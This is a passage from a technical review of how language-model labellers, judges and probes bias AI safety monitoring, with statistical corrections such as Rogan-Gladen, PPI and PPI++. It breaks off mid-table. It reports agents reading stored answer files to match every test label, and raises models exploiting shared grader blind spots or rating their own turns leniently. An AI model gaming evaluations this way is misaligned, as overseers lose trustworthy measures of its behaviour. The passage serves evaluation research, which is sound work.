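Both studies report scores above the limit. For Obeso and colleagues, the error rates on the Wikipedia passages give a limit of at most 0.83, however common invented items are. Yet their linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.87 against Claude's labels, and a version that also made small changes to the model scored 0.90. Claude may have labelled the real answers better than the altered passages, or the probes may have learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes. But the probes had learned more than Claude's labelling habits, because they also detected wrong answers to maths problems, which they had never seen in training.

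The test sets of McKenzie and colleagues contained equal numbers of each label, so the limit is the labeller's accuracy. If GPT-4o was wrong every time it disagreed with a reviewer, its accuracy was 0.87, and the probes exceeded that limit with an average of about 0.92. But the reviewers' own mistakes are a good enough explanation for the difference, so the result is weak evidence of copying.

The same uncertainty affects their finding that adding a few dozen labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved its score considerably. GPT-4o labelled both those examples and the test items, so part of the gain could come from the probe imitating GPT-4o more closely.

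### Graders in system cards

Developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests in a system card, and language models do some of the grading. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), describes a test of the grader's leniency. Anthropic asked Claude models to rate transcripts and told them in some cases that Claude had written the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably higher ratings when told this. The difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

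Few developers publish such a test, and the small effect in the stronger models is encouraging. But the test varies only the stated author, and Khullar and colleagues found that ratings change much more when the conversation itself implies that the grader took the action. A model could pass Anthropic's test and still rate its own earlier turns too leniently. The test also cannot detect mistakes that the grader and the graded model share.

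Comparing the grader with people can expose both problems. In *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with human experts 66% of the time when assessing complex professional work, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed with the experts less on work from capable OpenAI models, which the same source attributes to self-bias. But agreement was generally highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a person's, so agreement may have dropped partly because more capable models' work is harder to judge. Comparing OpenAI's models with equally capable models from other companies would separate the two explanations.

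Sometimes people read the transcripts themselves. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes running models through simulated situations with an auditing tool called Petri. Its researchers then review the transcripts by hand and publish the convincing examples of bad behaviour as case studies. This works well for showing that a behaviour exists, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs, because the researchers would also need to know how many cases they had missed.

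A grader can also influence the model before the evaluation begins. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's better alignment partly to changes in grading during reinforcement learning. If the graders in training and in the evaluation had the same blind spot, the model could learn to exploit it and the evaluation would record an improvement. Readers therefore need to know which graders were used in each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded, and warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

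### When agent, judge and answer key are all models

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote a prompt to get a better score. Every agent and judge came from a single model family. One judge rated the quality of code in 54 directories on a five-point scale, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference scores. Senior engineers provided the reference scores for only 15 directories. The other 39 were scored by a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. Wahi doesn't name that model's family, but acknowledges that the arrangement is an example of the problem the paper warns about, though the alternative was to have no benchmark.

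The judge matched the reference score exactly on 12 (80%) of the 15 directories used to tune its prompt, but on only 51.9% of all 54. If the 54 include those 15, it matched on 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting on the small tuning set. But the 15 tuning directories appear to be the ones the engineers scored, with a model supplying the other reference scores. If so, the drop could also have occurred because that model applied a different standard from the engineers. Engineers would need to score some of the 39 to show which explanation is right.

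The main improvement Wahi reports has the same weakness. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised the number of exact matches from 23 to 28. Since most of the reference scores came from a model, the change may have brought the judge closer to that model rather than to the engineers.

Human labels were also wrong in a contract-review task. The software that imported reviewers' decisions marked a clause as compliant whenever certain text was missing, even if the reviewer had described a violation in a comment. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses therefore appeared to be raising false alarms, and the optimising model deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Comparing a few stored labels with the reviewers' comments could have caught the error.

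Another faulty label helped Wahi discover that agents had read the stored answers. One contract test required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which an honest reading would not support. Agents still matched the labels on all 47 cases, including this one. Without access to the answer files, the score was 68.1%. Wahi now plants impossible cases, and a developer could do the same to find out whether a monitor has had access to its test labels. This wouldn't expose a monitor that had learned its labeller's habits, because a single planted error doesn't follow any habit.

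### The pipelines compared

| Pipeline | Source of training labels | Relation to the monitored model | Source of test labels | Human check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | Instructions to a helpful-only model | Presumably same developer | Model with model-written rubrics; ordinary traffic assumed harmless | Researchers examined high-scoring answers |
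| Probe on Claude Sonnet 4 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 | Same model, fine-tuned | Model with rubrics; public conversations assumed harmless | No agreement rate in the main text |
| Gemini probes (Kramár and colleagues) | Experts for short attacks and look-alikes; synthetic conversations; traffic assumed harmless | People for the difficult short prompts | Mostly the same kinds of source; a model checked one set | Experts labelled the short prompts; no agreement rate in the main text |
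| High-stakes probes (McKenzie and colleagues) | GPT-4o | Different company | GPT-4o | 87% agreement on 20 items per test set |
| Hallucination probes (Obeso and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search | Different company | Claude 4 Sonnet with web search for long answers | 84% agreement on 50 items; separate test with 904 inserted errors |
| Code-quality judge (Wahi) | None; prompt tuned on 15 directories | Judge from the same family as the other agents | Engineers for 15 directories, a model for 39 | Labelling model tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers |

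## Correcting the bias with a random sample of human labels

Most of the human checks on these pipelines produced an agreement rate, such as 84% on 50 items. An agreement rate shows that a labeller is imperfect, but not how much to adjust figures calculated from its labels. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or rely on informal fixes, such as combining several prompts. A developer can use human labels to make a proper adjustment if the transcripts people label are chosen at random.

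### Why random selection is enough

A validation subsample is a set of items, drawn with known probabilities, that receive gold labels as well as model labels. Count "harmful" as 1 and "harmless" as 0, and define the error on a transcript as its model label minus its gold label. The error is +1 for a false alarm, −1 for a missed case and 0 for a correct label. Then, by definition:

true rate = measured rate − average error

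In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, the labeller raised 99 false alarms and missed 40 of the 100 harmful transcripts. Its average error was therefore (99 − 40)/10,000, or 0.59 percentage points. Subtracting this from the measured rate of 1.59% gives the true rate of 1.0%.

The average error in a random subsample estimates the average error across the whole pool, which the developer can't see. This works whatever caused the errors, even if the labeller is the monitored model itself, is lenient towards its own work, or misses every polite request for help with fraud. On average, each kind of mistake is as common in the subsample as in the pool, so the developer doesn't need a theory of how the labeller goes wrong. Ludwig and colleagues argue that no such theory is available for language models, and that benchmark scores are weak evidence about errors on a new task.

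The selection probabilities can differ between transcripts, but the developer must know them and none can be zero. If people review only flagged transcripts, for example, unflagged harmful transcripts can never enter the subsample. The subsample must also come from the population that the figure describes, so a sample of last month's traffic can't reliably correct this month's rate. The methods below also treat the gold labels as correct.

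### Inverting the error rates

The oldest correction starts from the earlier formula, measured rate = false positive rate + J × prevalence, and solves it for prevalence:

estimated rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening. In the running example, the labeller has a false positive rate of 1% and a J of 0.59, so the estimate is (1.59% − 1%) / 0.59 = 1.0%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to model judges, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

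That uncertainty can be large when the behaviour is rare. If people label 500 random transcripts, about five will be harmful, so the estimate of sensitivity rests on five cases. The false positive rate is an even bigger problem. On average, the labeller wrongly flags about five of the 495 harmless transcripts, but if it flags eight, its estimated false positive rate is 1.62%, which is more than the measured rate, so the estimated prevalence is negative. This would happen in about one random sample in eight.

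The Rogan–Gladen estimator has the advantage that its error rates can come from a different population. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased under a kind of shift between the two datasets that biases the alternatives. A developer could therefore measure sensitivity on hundreds of known harmful transcripts instead of waiting for enough of them to turn up in a random sample. Lee and colleagues also explain how to divide the human labels between positive and negative items, starting with a pilot of about ten of each.

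This works only if the labeller's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the test transcripts and in real traffic, which is doubtful for a monitor. Harmful transcripts from red-teaming may be more blatant than those in real traffic. If the labeller catches 80% of the red-team cases but only 60% of the real ones, the estimate in the running example falls from 1.0% to 0.75%. If the labeller's false positive rate is 1.3% on the harmless test transcripts and 1.0% in traffic, the estimate falls to 0.49%.

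### Subtracting the average error

Angelopoulos et al. introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI) in *Science* in 2023. For a simple rate, PPI applies the first equation in this section directly. The developer subtracts the average error in the subsample from the rate measured in the large pool. This doesn't require estimating sensitivity or specificity, or dividing by J, which would magnify mistakes.

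PPI can still be less precise than using the human labels alone. If the pool is very large, nearly all of PPI's uncertainty comes from variation in the model's labelling errors within the subsample. In the running example, the model mislabels 1.39% of transcripts while only 1% are harmful, so its errors vary more than the human labels do. With 500 human labels, the standard error is 0.45 points using those labels alone and 0.53 points with PPI.

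Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the model labels a weight, w:

estimate = harmful share of the subsample + w × (measured rate in the pool − measured rate in the subsample)

A weight of 0 ignores the model labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Any weight fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, because the two measured rates in the brackets are equal on average.

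For example, suppose that eight of the 500 transcripts in the subsample are harmful, or 1.6%. The labeller has flagged ten of the 500, or 2.0%, compared with 1.59% of the pool. The higher rate suggests that the subsample contains more than its share of harmful transcripts, so the estimate should come down. With a weight of 0.37, it falls from 1.6% to 1.45%.

If the pool is very large, the best weight is the covariance between model and gold labels divided by the variance of the model labels. For yes-or-no labels, this equals the difference in the chance of harm between flagged and unflagged transcripts. Here, 60 of the 159 flagged transcripts are harmful (38%), compared with 40 of the 9,841 others (0.4%), so each flag counts as about 0.37 of a harmful transcript.

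The developer has to estimate the weight from the subsample. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the corrected estimate is at least as precise as using the human labels alone. In small samples with only a few harmful transcripts, the estimated weight is uncertain.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these methods. With 500 random human labels and a very large pool of model labels, they give these results for the running example:

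| Method | Standard error, in points | Human labels needed to match 500 used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.45 | 500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.84 | about 1,770 |
| PPI | 0.53 | about 700 |
| PPI++ (weight 0.37) | 0.39 | about 390 |

Rogan–Gladen does worst partly because it uses the gold labels only to estimate error rates and ignores what share of those labels are "harmful". Chen and colleagues prove that PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also show that, with yes-or-no labels and no other information about the transcripts, no standard estimator does better than PPI++ with the best weight, again in large samples.

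Even so, the model labels save only about a fifth of the human labels. With a very large pool, the share saved is the squared correlation between model and gold labels:

share saved = J² × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (measured rate × (1 − measured rate))

This gives a saving of 22% in the running example. The saving is small partly because the labeller's J is low and partly because harmful transcripts are rare, so most of the flags are false. If 20% of transcripts were harmful, the same labeller would give a saving of 50%. At a prevalence of 1%, raising its sensitivity from 60% to 90% would increase the saving to 42%, while cutting its false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 51%.

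In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) found that corrected estimates were more precise when they kept the labeller's probabilities instead of rounding them to yes-or-no labels. They point out that rounding discards information about borderline cases.

A developer who tracks several behaviours must also decide how to divide the human labels between them. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) base this decision on the variance that remains after the PPI++ correction. If all the estimates are equally important and each label costs the same, the best number of labels for a behaviour is proportional to the square root of that variance. A behaviour with four times the remaining variance should get twice as many labels. The variances are unknown at first, so their method estimates them as the human labels arrive.

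### Unequal sampling and regressions

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method called design-based supervised learning (DSL), which allows some transcripts to have a higher chance of review than others. It starts with a predicted label for every transcript, and corrects the prediction for those that people reviewed:

corrected label = predicted label + (gold label − predicted label) / probability of review

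A transcript that nobody reviewed keeps its predicted label. Suppose a harmful transcript, whose true label is 1, has a predicted label of 0 and a 1 in 20 chance of review. If people review it, its corrected label is 0 + (1 - 0) / (1/20) = 20. Otherwise it stays 0. A label of 20 makes no sense for a single transcript, but the average over many random draws is 1, the true label. The same calculation works for any prediction, however wrong, so bad predictions make the final estimate less precise but don't bias it.

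The prediction can be the labeller's output itself. Egami and colleagues instead train a model to predict the gold label from the labeller's output and other features of the text. They split the data into groups and predict each group's labels with a model trained on the other groups, so no gold label influences its own prediction.

Sampling flagged transcripts at a higher rate than unflagged ones can save many human labels. Suppose the pool contains a million transcripts and the labeller has flagged 15,900 of them. A simple random sample of 500 would contain only about eight flagged transcripts, although their true status is the most uncertain. If people instead review 55 flagged and 445 unflagged transcripts, the standard error falls from 0.39 to 0.31 points, about what 1,000 human labels would give on their own. However, each unflagged transcript in the sample then represents about 2,200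 in the pool. The sample would contain only about two harmful transcripts that the labeller missed, and finding one more would raise the estimate by 0.22 points.

The developer should set the sampling plan before the review starts. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes a fixed plan. If early findings determine which transcripts people review next, the selection probabilities change, and the developer needs a newer method that allows for this.

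Corrected labels can also serve as the outcome in a regression, for example one that estimates how the rate of harmful behaviour changes with conversation length. The estimate is unbiased in large samples even if the labeller misses more harm in long conversations. Egami and colleagues describe the method for labels used as the outcome of a regression, and other uses need other corrections.

### Testing whether errors differ between groups

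The same subsample can show whether a comparison between two models is sound. The labeller in the earlier example caught 50% of its own model's harmful outputs and 80% of another model's. The true rates of harmful output were 6% for its own model and 5% for the other, but its labels made its own model look better by 1.01 percentage points.

To detect this, the developer has people label random outputs from both models, then regresses the labeller's error on a variable that is 1 for the labeller's own model and 0 for the other. The slope is the difference between the two average errors, here −2.01 points. Subtracting it from the measured difference of −1.01 points gives the true difference of +1 point. The same method works for any linear regression with model labels as the outcome.

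A nonzero slope doesn't prove that the error is differential. A labeller with the same sensitivity and specificity on both models has different average errors if one model misbehaves more often. For example, a labeller with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate overestimates a true rate of 2% by 0.58 percentage points on average, and a true rate of 1% by 0.79 points. The developer can test for differential error by running the regression separately on outputs with a harmful gold label and on those with a harmless one. The first regression compares the labeller's sensitivity on the two models, and the second compares its false positive rates.

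Separate regressions can also make a large gap in sensitivity easier to detect. With 500 human labels per model, the overall slope of −2.01 points would have a standard error of 1.08 points, which is too large to distinguish the slope reliably from zero. An 80% chance of a significant result would require about 1,100 labels per model. But the same 500 labels would include about 30 harmful outputs from one model and 25 from the other, and the 30-point gap in sensitivity would have a standard error of about 12 points.

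Adding transcript length or topic to these regressions can show whether the gap comes from something other than authorship. If the gap disappears after controlling for length, the labeller may just be worse at long transcripts. The raw comparison between the two models would still be wrong and need the full correction.

A non-significant slope is weak evidence that the labels are safe to compare. With 100 labels per model, the overall slope would have a standard error of 2.4 points, so the test would usually miss a distortion large enough to reverse the ranking. The developer should check whether the confidence interval excludes distortions that would matter.

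### Why a judge no better than the model saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, any correction of this kind can at best halve the number of human labels needed, even with unlimited judge labels.

To see why, suppose that 100 of a model's 10,000 outputs are harmful and that a judge also makes 100 mistakes when it labels them. The saving depends on what kinds of mistake they are:

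| The judge's 100 mistakes | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 100 | 100 | 49% |
| Half of each kind | 50 | 50 | 24% |
| All missed cases | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the best case, the judge catches every harmful output, but half of its 200 flags are false. The developer then knows that the harmful outputs are among those 200 but not which half they are, so about half of the developer's original uncertainty remains.

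The theorem's limit applies when the judge's labels agree with the gold labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model produces good outputs, such as correct answers or safe responses. Dorner and colleagues also assume yes-or-no gold labels, a simple random sample for human review, and an unbiased estimator that doesn't model how the judge's accuracy varies between prompts. They prove a similar limit for judges that give scores or probabilities, but only for PPI++.

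The limit therefore affects a developer whose best available judge is about as capable as the model under test, provided that judging an output is about as hard as producing a good one. Self-labelling may be worse, because a model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes, which moves it towards the bottom row of the table. In the extreme case, a model's own answers serve as the answer key, so it marks them all correct and its labels do not reduce the number of human labels needed.

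When misbehaviour is rare, the limit can also apply to a judge much more capable than the model. The labeller in the running example is right 98.61% of the time, but the model behaves safely 99% of the time, so the labels can save at most half of the human work, and they save 22%. If the model behaved safely 99.9% of the time, a judge would have to be more than 99.9% accurate for the limit not to apply.

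A better judge can reduce the number of human labels further, but a large reduction requires a judge that makes few mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the model has bad outputs, where ε is between 0 and 1, the number of human labels can fall by a factor of at most 2/ε. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as there are bad outputs, the number can fall to a quarter at best. To cut it by 90% when 100 of 10,000 outputs are bad, the judge would have to make no more than 20 mistakes, and even that might not be enough.

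A judge with high agreement and an accurate average doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a judge flags 1% of outputs at random, and 1% of outputs are harmful. It agrees with the gold labels 98% of the time, and its measured rate is right on average, but its flags carry no information about which outputs are harmful.

There are ways around the limit. Judging can be much easier than doing the task, as when a program can run tests on the model's code. Dorner and colleagues add that a specialised evaluator may be more accurate than a general model, and that more sophisticated sampling may help. For example, the sample of 55 flagged and 445 unflagged transcripts was worth about twice as many human labels, whereas the running example's labeller saves only 22% under simple random sampling.

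### Correcting a monitor's test results

The same methods can correct a monitor's test results. The probe that copied its labeller's mistakes had an apparent precision of 92% and a true precision of 37.5%. If people label a random sample of 100 of its alarms, the estimate of its precision has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is easily small enough to reveal the gap.

Recall is harder to correct, because the developer must also find harmful transcripts that the probe missed. A random sample of 500 transcripts would contain about five harmful ones, and a recall estimate based on those five would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The developer can reduce this error by sampling more heavily from transcripts that the probe or the labeller flagged, as long as the rest still have a known chance of being reviewed.

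### Repairing the monitor

Correcting the figure does not change the monitor, so the probe still flags and misses the same transcripts. Gold labels can also help repair the monitor, starting with its threshold.

False alarms always score above the threshold, so counting them doesn't require human labels for the whole test set. The developer can sort 10,000 random transcripts by the probe's score and have people review them from the top down. In the running example, they would find 100 false alarms among the first 160 transcripts. Since about 9,900 of the 10,000 are harmless, the false positive rate is 1.0%. According to the model's labels, only 13 of those alarms are false, a rate of 0.13%. A developer willing to accept 1% would conclude from the model's labels that the threshold could safely be lowered, and users would then face many more false alarms than intended.

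A probe that ranks transcripts wrongly needs different training, not just a new threshold. A human-labelled subsample can provide estimates of the labeller's sensitivity and specificity for use in the corrected loss from Natarajan and colleagues, but that loss doesn't correct for errors concentrated in particular kinds of transcript.

PPI++ offers a training loss that does:

corrected loss = loss on gold labels in the subsample + w × (loss on model labels in the pool − loss on model labels in the subsample)

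On average, this equals the loss the probe would have if every transcript had a gold label, whatever the pattern of the labeller's errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if w is between 0 and 1, this loss is easy to minimise for logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe. *Semi-Supervised Learning via Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference for Wireless Systems* (2024) describes training models with the same loss.

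In the earlier example of polite requests for a fake invoice, the probe learned a score of 18% although 90% of the requests were harmful. Suppose the gold subsample contains 50 of these requests, 45 of them harmful, and the labeller flagged nine of the 50. With w = 1, the corrected loss moves the probe's score from 18% to roughly 18% − (18% − 90%) = 90%. If the subsample contains no such requests, it provides no direct evidence that the labeller was wrong about them.

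This is a serious limitation when harmful behaviour is rare. A probe may take thousands of activations as input, but if 1% of transcripts are harmful, a random subsample of 500 would contain only about five harmful examples for the correction. The corrected loss would be right on average, but the probe trained on it could vary a lot from one subsample to the next.

A simpler repair is to retrain the probe on gold labels, either alone or together with the model labels but weighted more heavily. The gold examples don't have to be random, so the developer can look for the kinds of transcript that the labeller gets wrong, such as polite requests for help with fraud, and have people label many of them. A few dozen may be enough to improve the probe, as they seemed to be for McKenzie and colleagues. Repeating their experiment with human labels for both the added examples and the test set would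 show how much of the improvement was real.

Examples chosen this way can't be used to estimate rates, because the developer doesn't know how likely each one was to be selected. The developer therefore needs a separate random sample to test the repaired probe. Testing it on the gold labels it was trained on would overstate its accuracy.

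## How the corrections perform in simulations and on real data

PPI++ needs human labels on outputs from every model whose rate it estimates. Rogan–Gladen may need fewer human labels, because it requires only the labeller's sensitivity and false positive rate, which a developer could measure once on an old model's outputs and reuse for each new model. Fiedler warns that this works only if the labeller's errors depend on the true label alone, not on which model wrote the text.

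### Reusing one model's error rates for another

Suppose a developer measures the error rates on an old model and applies them to a new one. Fiedler shows that, with plenty of data, the new model's estimated rate is off by this amount:

error = (true rate × sensitivity gap − (1 − true rate) × specificity gap) / J

The true rate is the new model's, each gap is the new model's figure minus the old model's, and J is the labeller's J on the old model. The same gaps shift the estimate four times as much when J is 0.2 as when it is 0.8. When harm is rare, the specificity gap matters most. At a true rate of 1% and a J of 0.59, a one-point gap in specificity shifts the estimate by about 1.7 points, which is more than the rate itself.

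Suppose the labeller catches 50% of its own model's harmful outputs and 80% of another model's, with 1% false positives on both. The true rates of harmful output are 6% for its own model and 5% for the other. If the developer corrects both estimates with the labeller's error rates on the other model, they become 3.7% and 5.0%. The labeller's own model then looks 1.28 points better than the other, up from 1.01 points before the correction, although it is actually 1 point worse.

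The correction couldn't have fixed this comparison. When both estimates use the same error rates, the corrected difference is the measured difference divided by J, which is positive, so the sign doesn't change. The standard error grows by roughly the same factor, so a significant result in the wrong direction usually stays significant. Switching to PPI++ doesn't help either. Fiedler proves that if PPI++ is used with labels borrowed from another model in this way, the weight that would make it unbiased turns it into Rogan–Gladen.

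Fiedler also simulated comparisons between two models whose accuracy differed by 5 percentage points. In one set of simulations, the judge's J was 0.3 on the first model and the same or higher on the second. The bias from using the same error rates for both models grew with the gap in J. At a gap of 0.3, the corrected difference was further from the truth than the raw one, and its confidence intervals contained the truth less often.

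Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed much of the bias, but at low J the Rogan–Gladen estimates varied too much to be competitive. PPI++, with labels from both models, stayed close throughout to its intended coverage, the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true value.

### A confident comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler's real data come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key supplied the gold labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest to test the corrections.

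In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on the test questions. The table gives each method's estimate of that difference in points, with its 95% interval. "Shared" means that Qwen's error rates served for both models, as if Qwen were the old model and Gemma 3 a new one without labels:

| Method | Gold labels used | Gemma 4 31B as judge | Mistral Large as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
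| Raw judge labels | 0 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | 239 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | 478 | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ | about 239 | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| PPI++, twice the labels | 478 | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

The estimate already pointed in the wrong direction, and the shared correction moved it further from the truth. The error became 1.6 times as large with the Gemma judge and 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large, and the intervals gave no indication that the estimates were unreliable. With separate error rates, the intervals were too wide to be useful.

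The diagnostics clearly showed that the Gemma judge's J was lower on Gemma 3's answers (0.18, interval 0.03 to 0.34) than on Qwen's (0.53, interval 0.42 to 0.64). The unrelated Mistral Large had a similar gap (0.09 and 0.38), so the Gemma judge's relation to Gemma 3 doesn't fully explain the difference. Each judge rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% or 2% of Qwen's. Gemma 3 may have left more steps out of its explanations, which could make any judge stricter.

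PPI++ got the sign of the difference right but made it nearly three times too large, mostly because the labelled questions happened to suit Gemma 3 better than the test questions did. The published error rates imply that Gemma 3 answered 193 of the 239 labelled questions correctly and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points. PPI++ gives little weight to a poor judge, so its estimate stayed close to the gap in the gold labels alone. Fiedler instead treats the error as evidence that no estimator is trustworthy when the judge is this poor.

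In maths, the diagnostics looked much better. The Gemma judge's J differed by only 0.03 between the two models, with an interval (−0.14 to 0.08) that included zero. Gemma 3 was actually 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, yet the shared correction estimated that it was 5.7 points behind, with an interval of 1.0 to 10.6. The judge had accepted 88% of Gemma 3's correct answers and 92% of Qwen's. By the formula above, that gap in sensitivity is enough to lower Gemma 3's estimated accuracy by about 4.5 points. PPI++ estimated that Gemma 3 was 0.8 points behind, with an interval that easily included the true difference.

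Raw labels can also give the right difference by luck. In law, the two models' accuracy was 72% and 70% according to Mistral Large's labels, but their true accuracy was 33% and 31%. The measured difference of 2.5 points was close to the true 2.6 because the two large errors almost cancelled.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* found similar problems when comparing prompts instead of models. It examined how often six models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists when users pressed them in different ways. The automatic labeller's false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across prompts, but with 48 reference labels per prompt, even this spread wasn't statistically significant.

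With those few labels, a separate Rogan–Gladen correction estimated the difference between two prompts at 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. With reference labels for all 300 matched pairs of responses, the estimate was 7.0 points (2.1 to 11.8). Because the reference labels came from another language model, the study is better evidence of how uncertain a correction can be than of the true difference.

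### Which estimator is most precise

Chen and colleagues compared the corrections under conditions that suit them all, with a random human-labelled subsample from the same population. Each simulated dataset had 2,000 items, of which 10% to 90% were truly positive. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each between 60% and 80%, and people labelled about 20, 100 or 200 items. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals.

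Besides Rogan–Gladen, PPI and PPI++, they tested an efficient estimator, which has the smallest possible variance in large samples. It replaces each model label with the share of gold positives among items with that label. In the running example, a flagged transcript would count as 0.38 of a harmful one and an unflagged transcript as 0.004. The estimator then uses the human labels to correct the average of these values.

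Intervals computed from the raw labels usually missed the true rate, while those from every correction covered it close to 90% of the time or more. The corrections differed mainly in precision. PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave almost identical intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When the judge had 60% sensitivity and specificity, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were roughly ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

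The results on real data were similar. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. The researchers used a random 10% of the human votes for correction and repeated the split 1,000 times:

| Method | Average width of the 90% interval | Coverage |
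|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | Not comparable | From 0% to nearly 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
| PPI | 0.35 to 0.44 | Slightly above 90% |
| PPI++ and the efficient estimator | 0.27 to 0.30 | About 90% |

A Rogan–Gladen interval that covers at least three-quarters of the possible range is nearly always right and nearly useless.

The efficient estimator has an advantage over PPI++ when a judge gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels. PPI++ multiplies every score by the same weight, which works well if the true value rises in a straight line with the score. If nearly all the real harm is in transcripts that a judge scores 9 or 10, a flexible curve fits better. In simulations with this kind of curved relationship, both methods kept their coverage, but the efficient estimator with a flexible curve had narrower intervals.

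Rogan–Gladen is still preferable when the share of positives differs between the labelled items and the items under test, as Lee and colleagues confirmed in simulations. For example, if a judge has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and half of the test answers are correct but only a quarter of the labelled ones are, PPI's estimate would be 10 points too low. Rogan–Gladen loses this advantage if the judge's error rates also change, as they did between Fiedler's two models.

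Chen's simulations don't cover rare misbehaviour, since at least 10% of items were positive in every setting. They also made all errors random within each true class and didn't test reusing error rates from another model.

### Whether the judge adds anything to the human labels

A correction with the right coverage is useful only if it gives a better estimate than the human labels alone. Chen and colleagues didn't include that baseline. Their Chatbot Arena samples contained about 41 to 49 human labels, for which a standard 90% interval is at most 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the intervals from PPI++. The judges' estimated J was only 0.14 to 0.46, so their labels could add little information.

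Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate a judge must be for Rogan–Gladen to beat the human labels alone, even with unlimited judge labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when 50% of items are positive, 93% when 10% are, and 99% when 1% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

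The standard for PPI++ is lower and depends on the squared correlation between judge and human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated many kinds of judge error and data. The corrected tests performed as if there were about 1.5 times as many human labels at a squared correlation of 0.4, and about 2.3 times as many at 0.6. Below 0.2 the gain could almost vanish, and Arawjo advises against using such a judge. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found the same pattern with a related method, which narrowed intervals by a third at a correlation of 0.9 and by almost nothing at 0.1.

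The running example's labeller has a squared correlation of 0.22, barely above Arawjo's minimum, even though its J is 0.59. J alone therefore doesn't show whether a correction will save many labels when harm is rare. Arawjo's recommended minimum of 30 human labels per group is also too few for rare behaviour. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, a random sample of 30 contains none of them about 74% of the time.

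### False findings and missed ones

The largest study of uncorrected model labels comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from 21 datasets. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if using model labels instead of gold labels changed whether the difference was statistically significant, or changed its direction.

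About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models and 50% with the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the gold labels:

| Labels from | False findings | Missed differences | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
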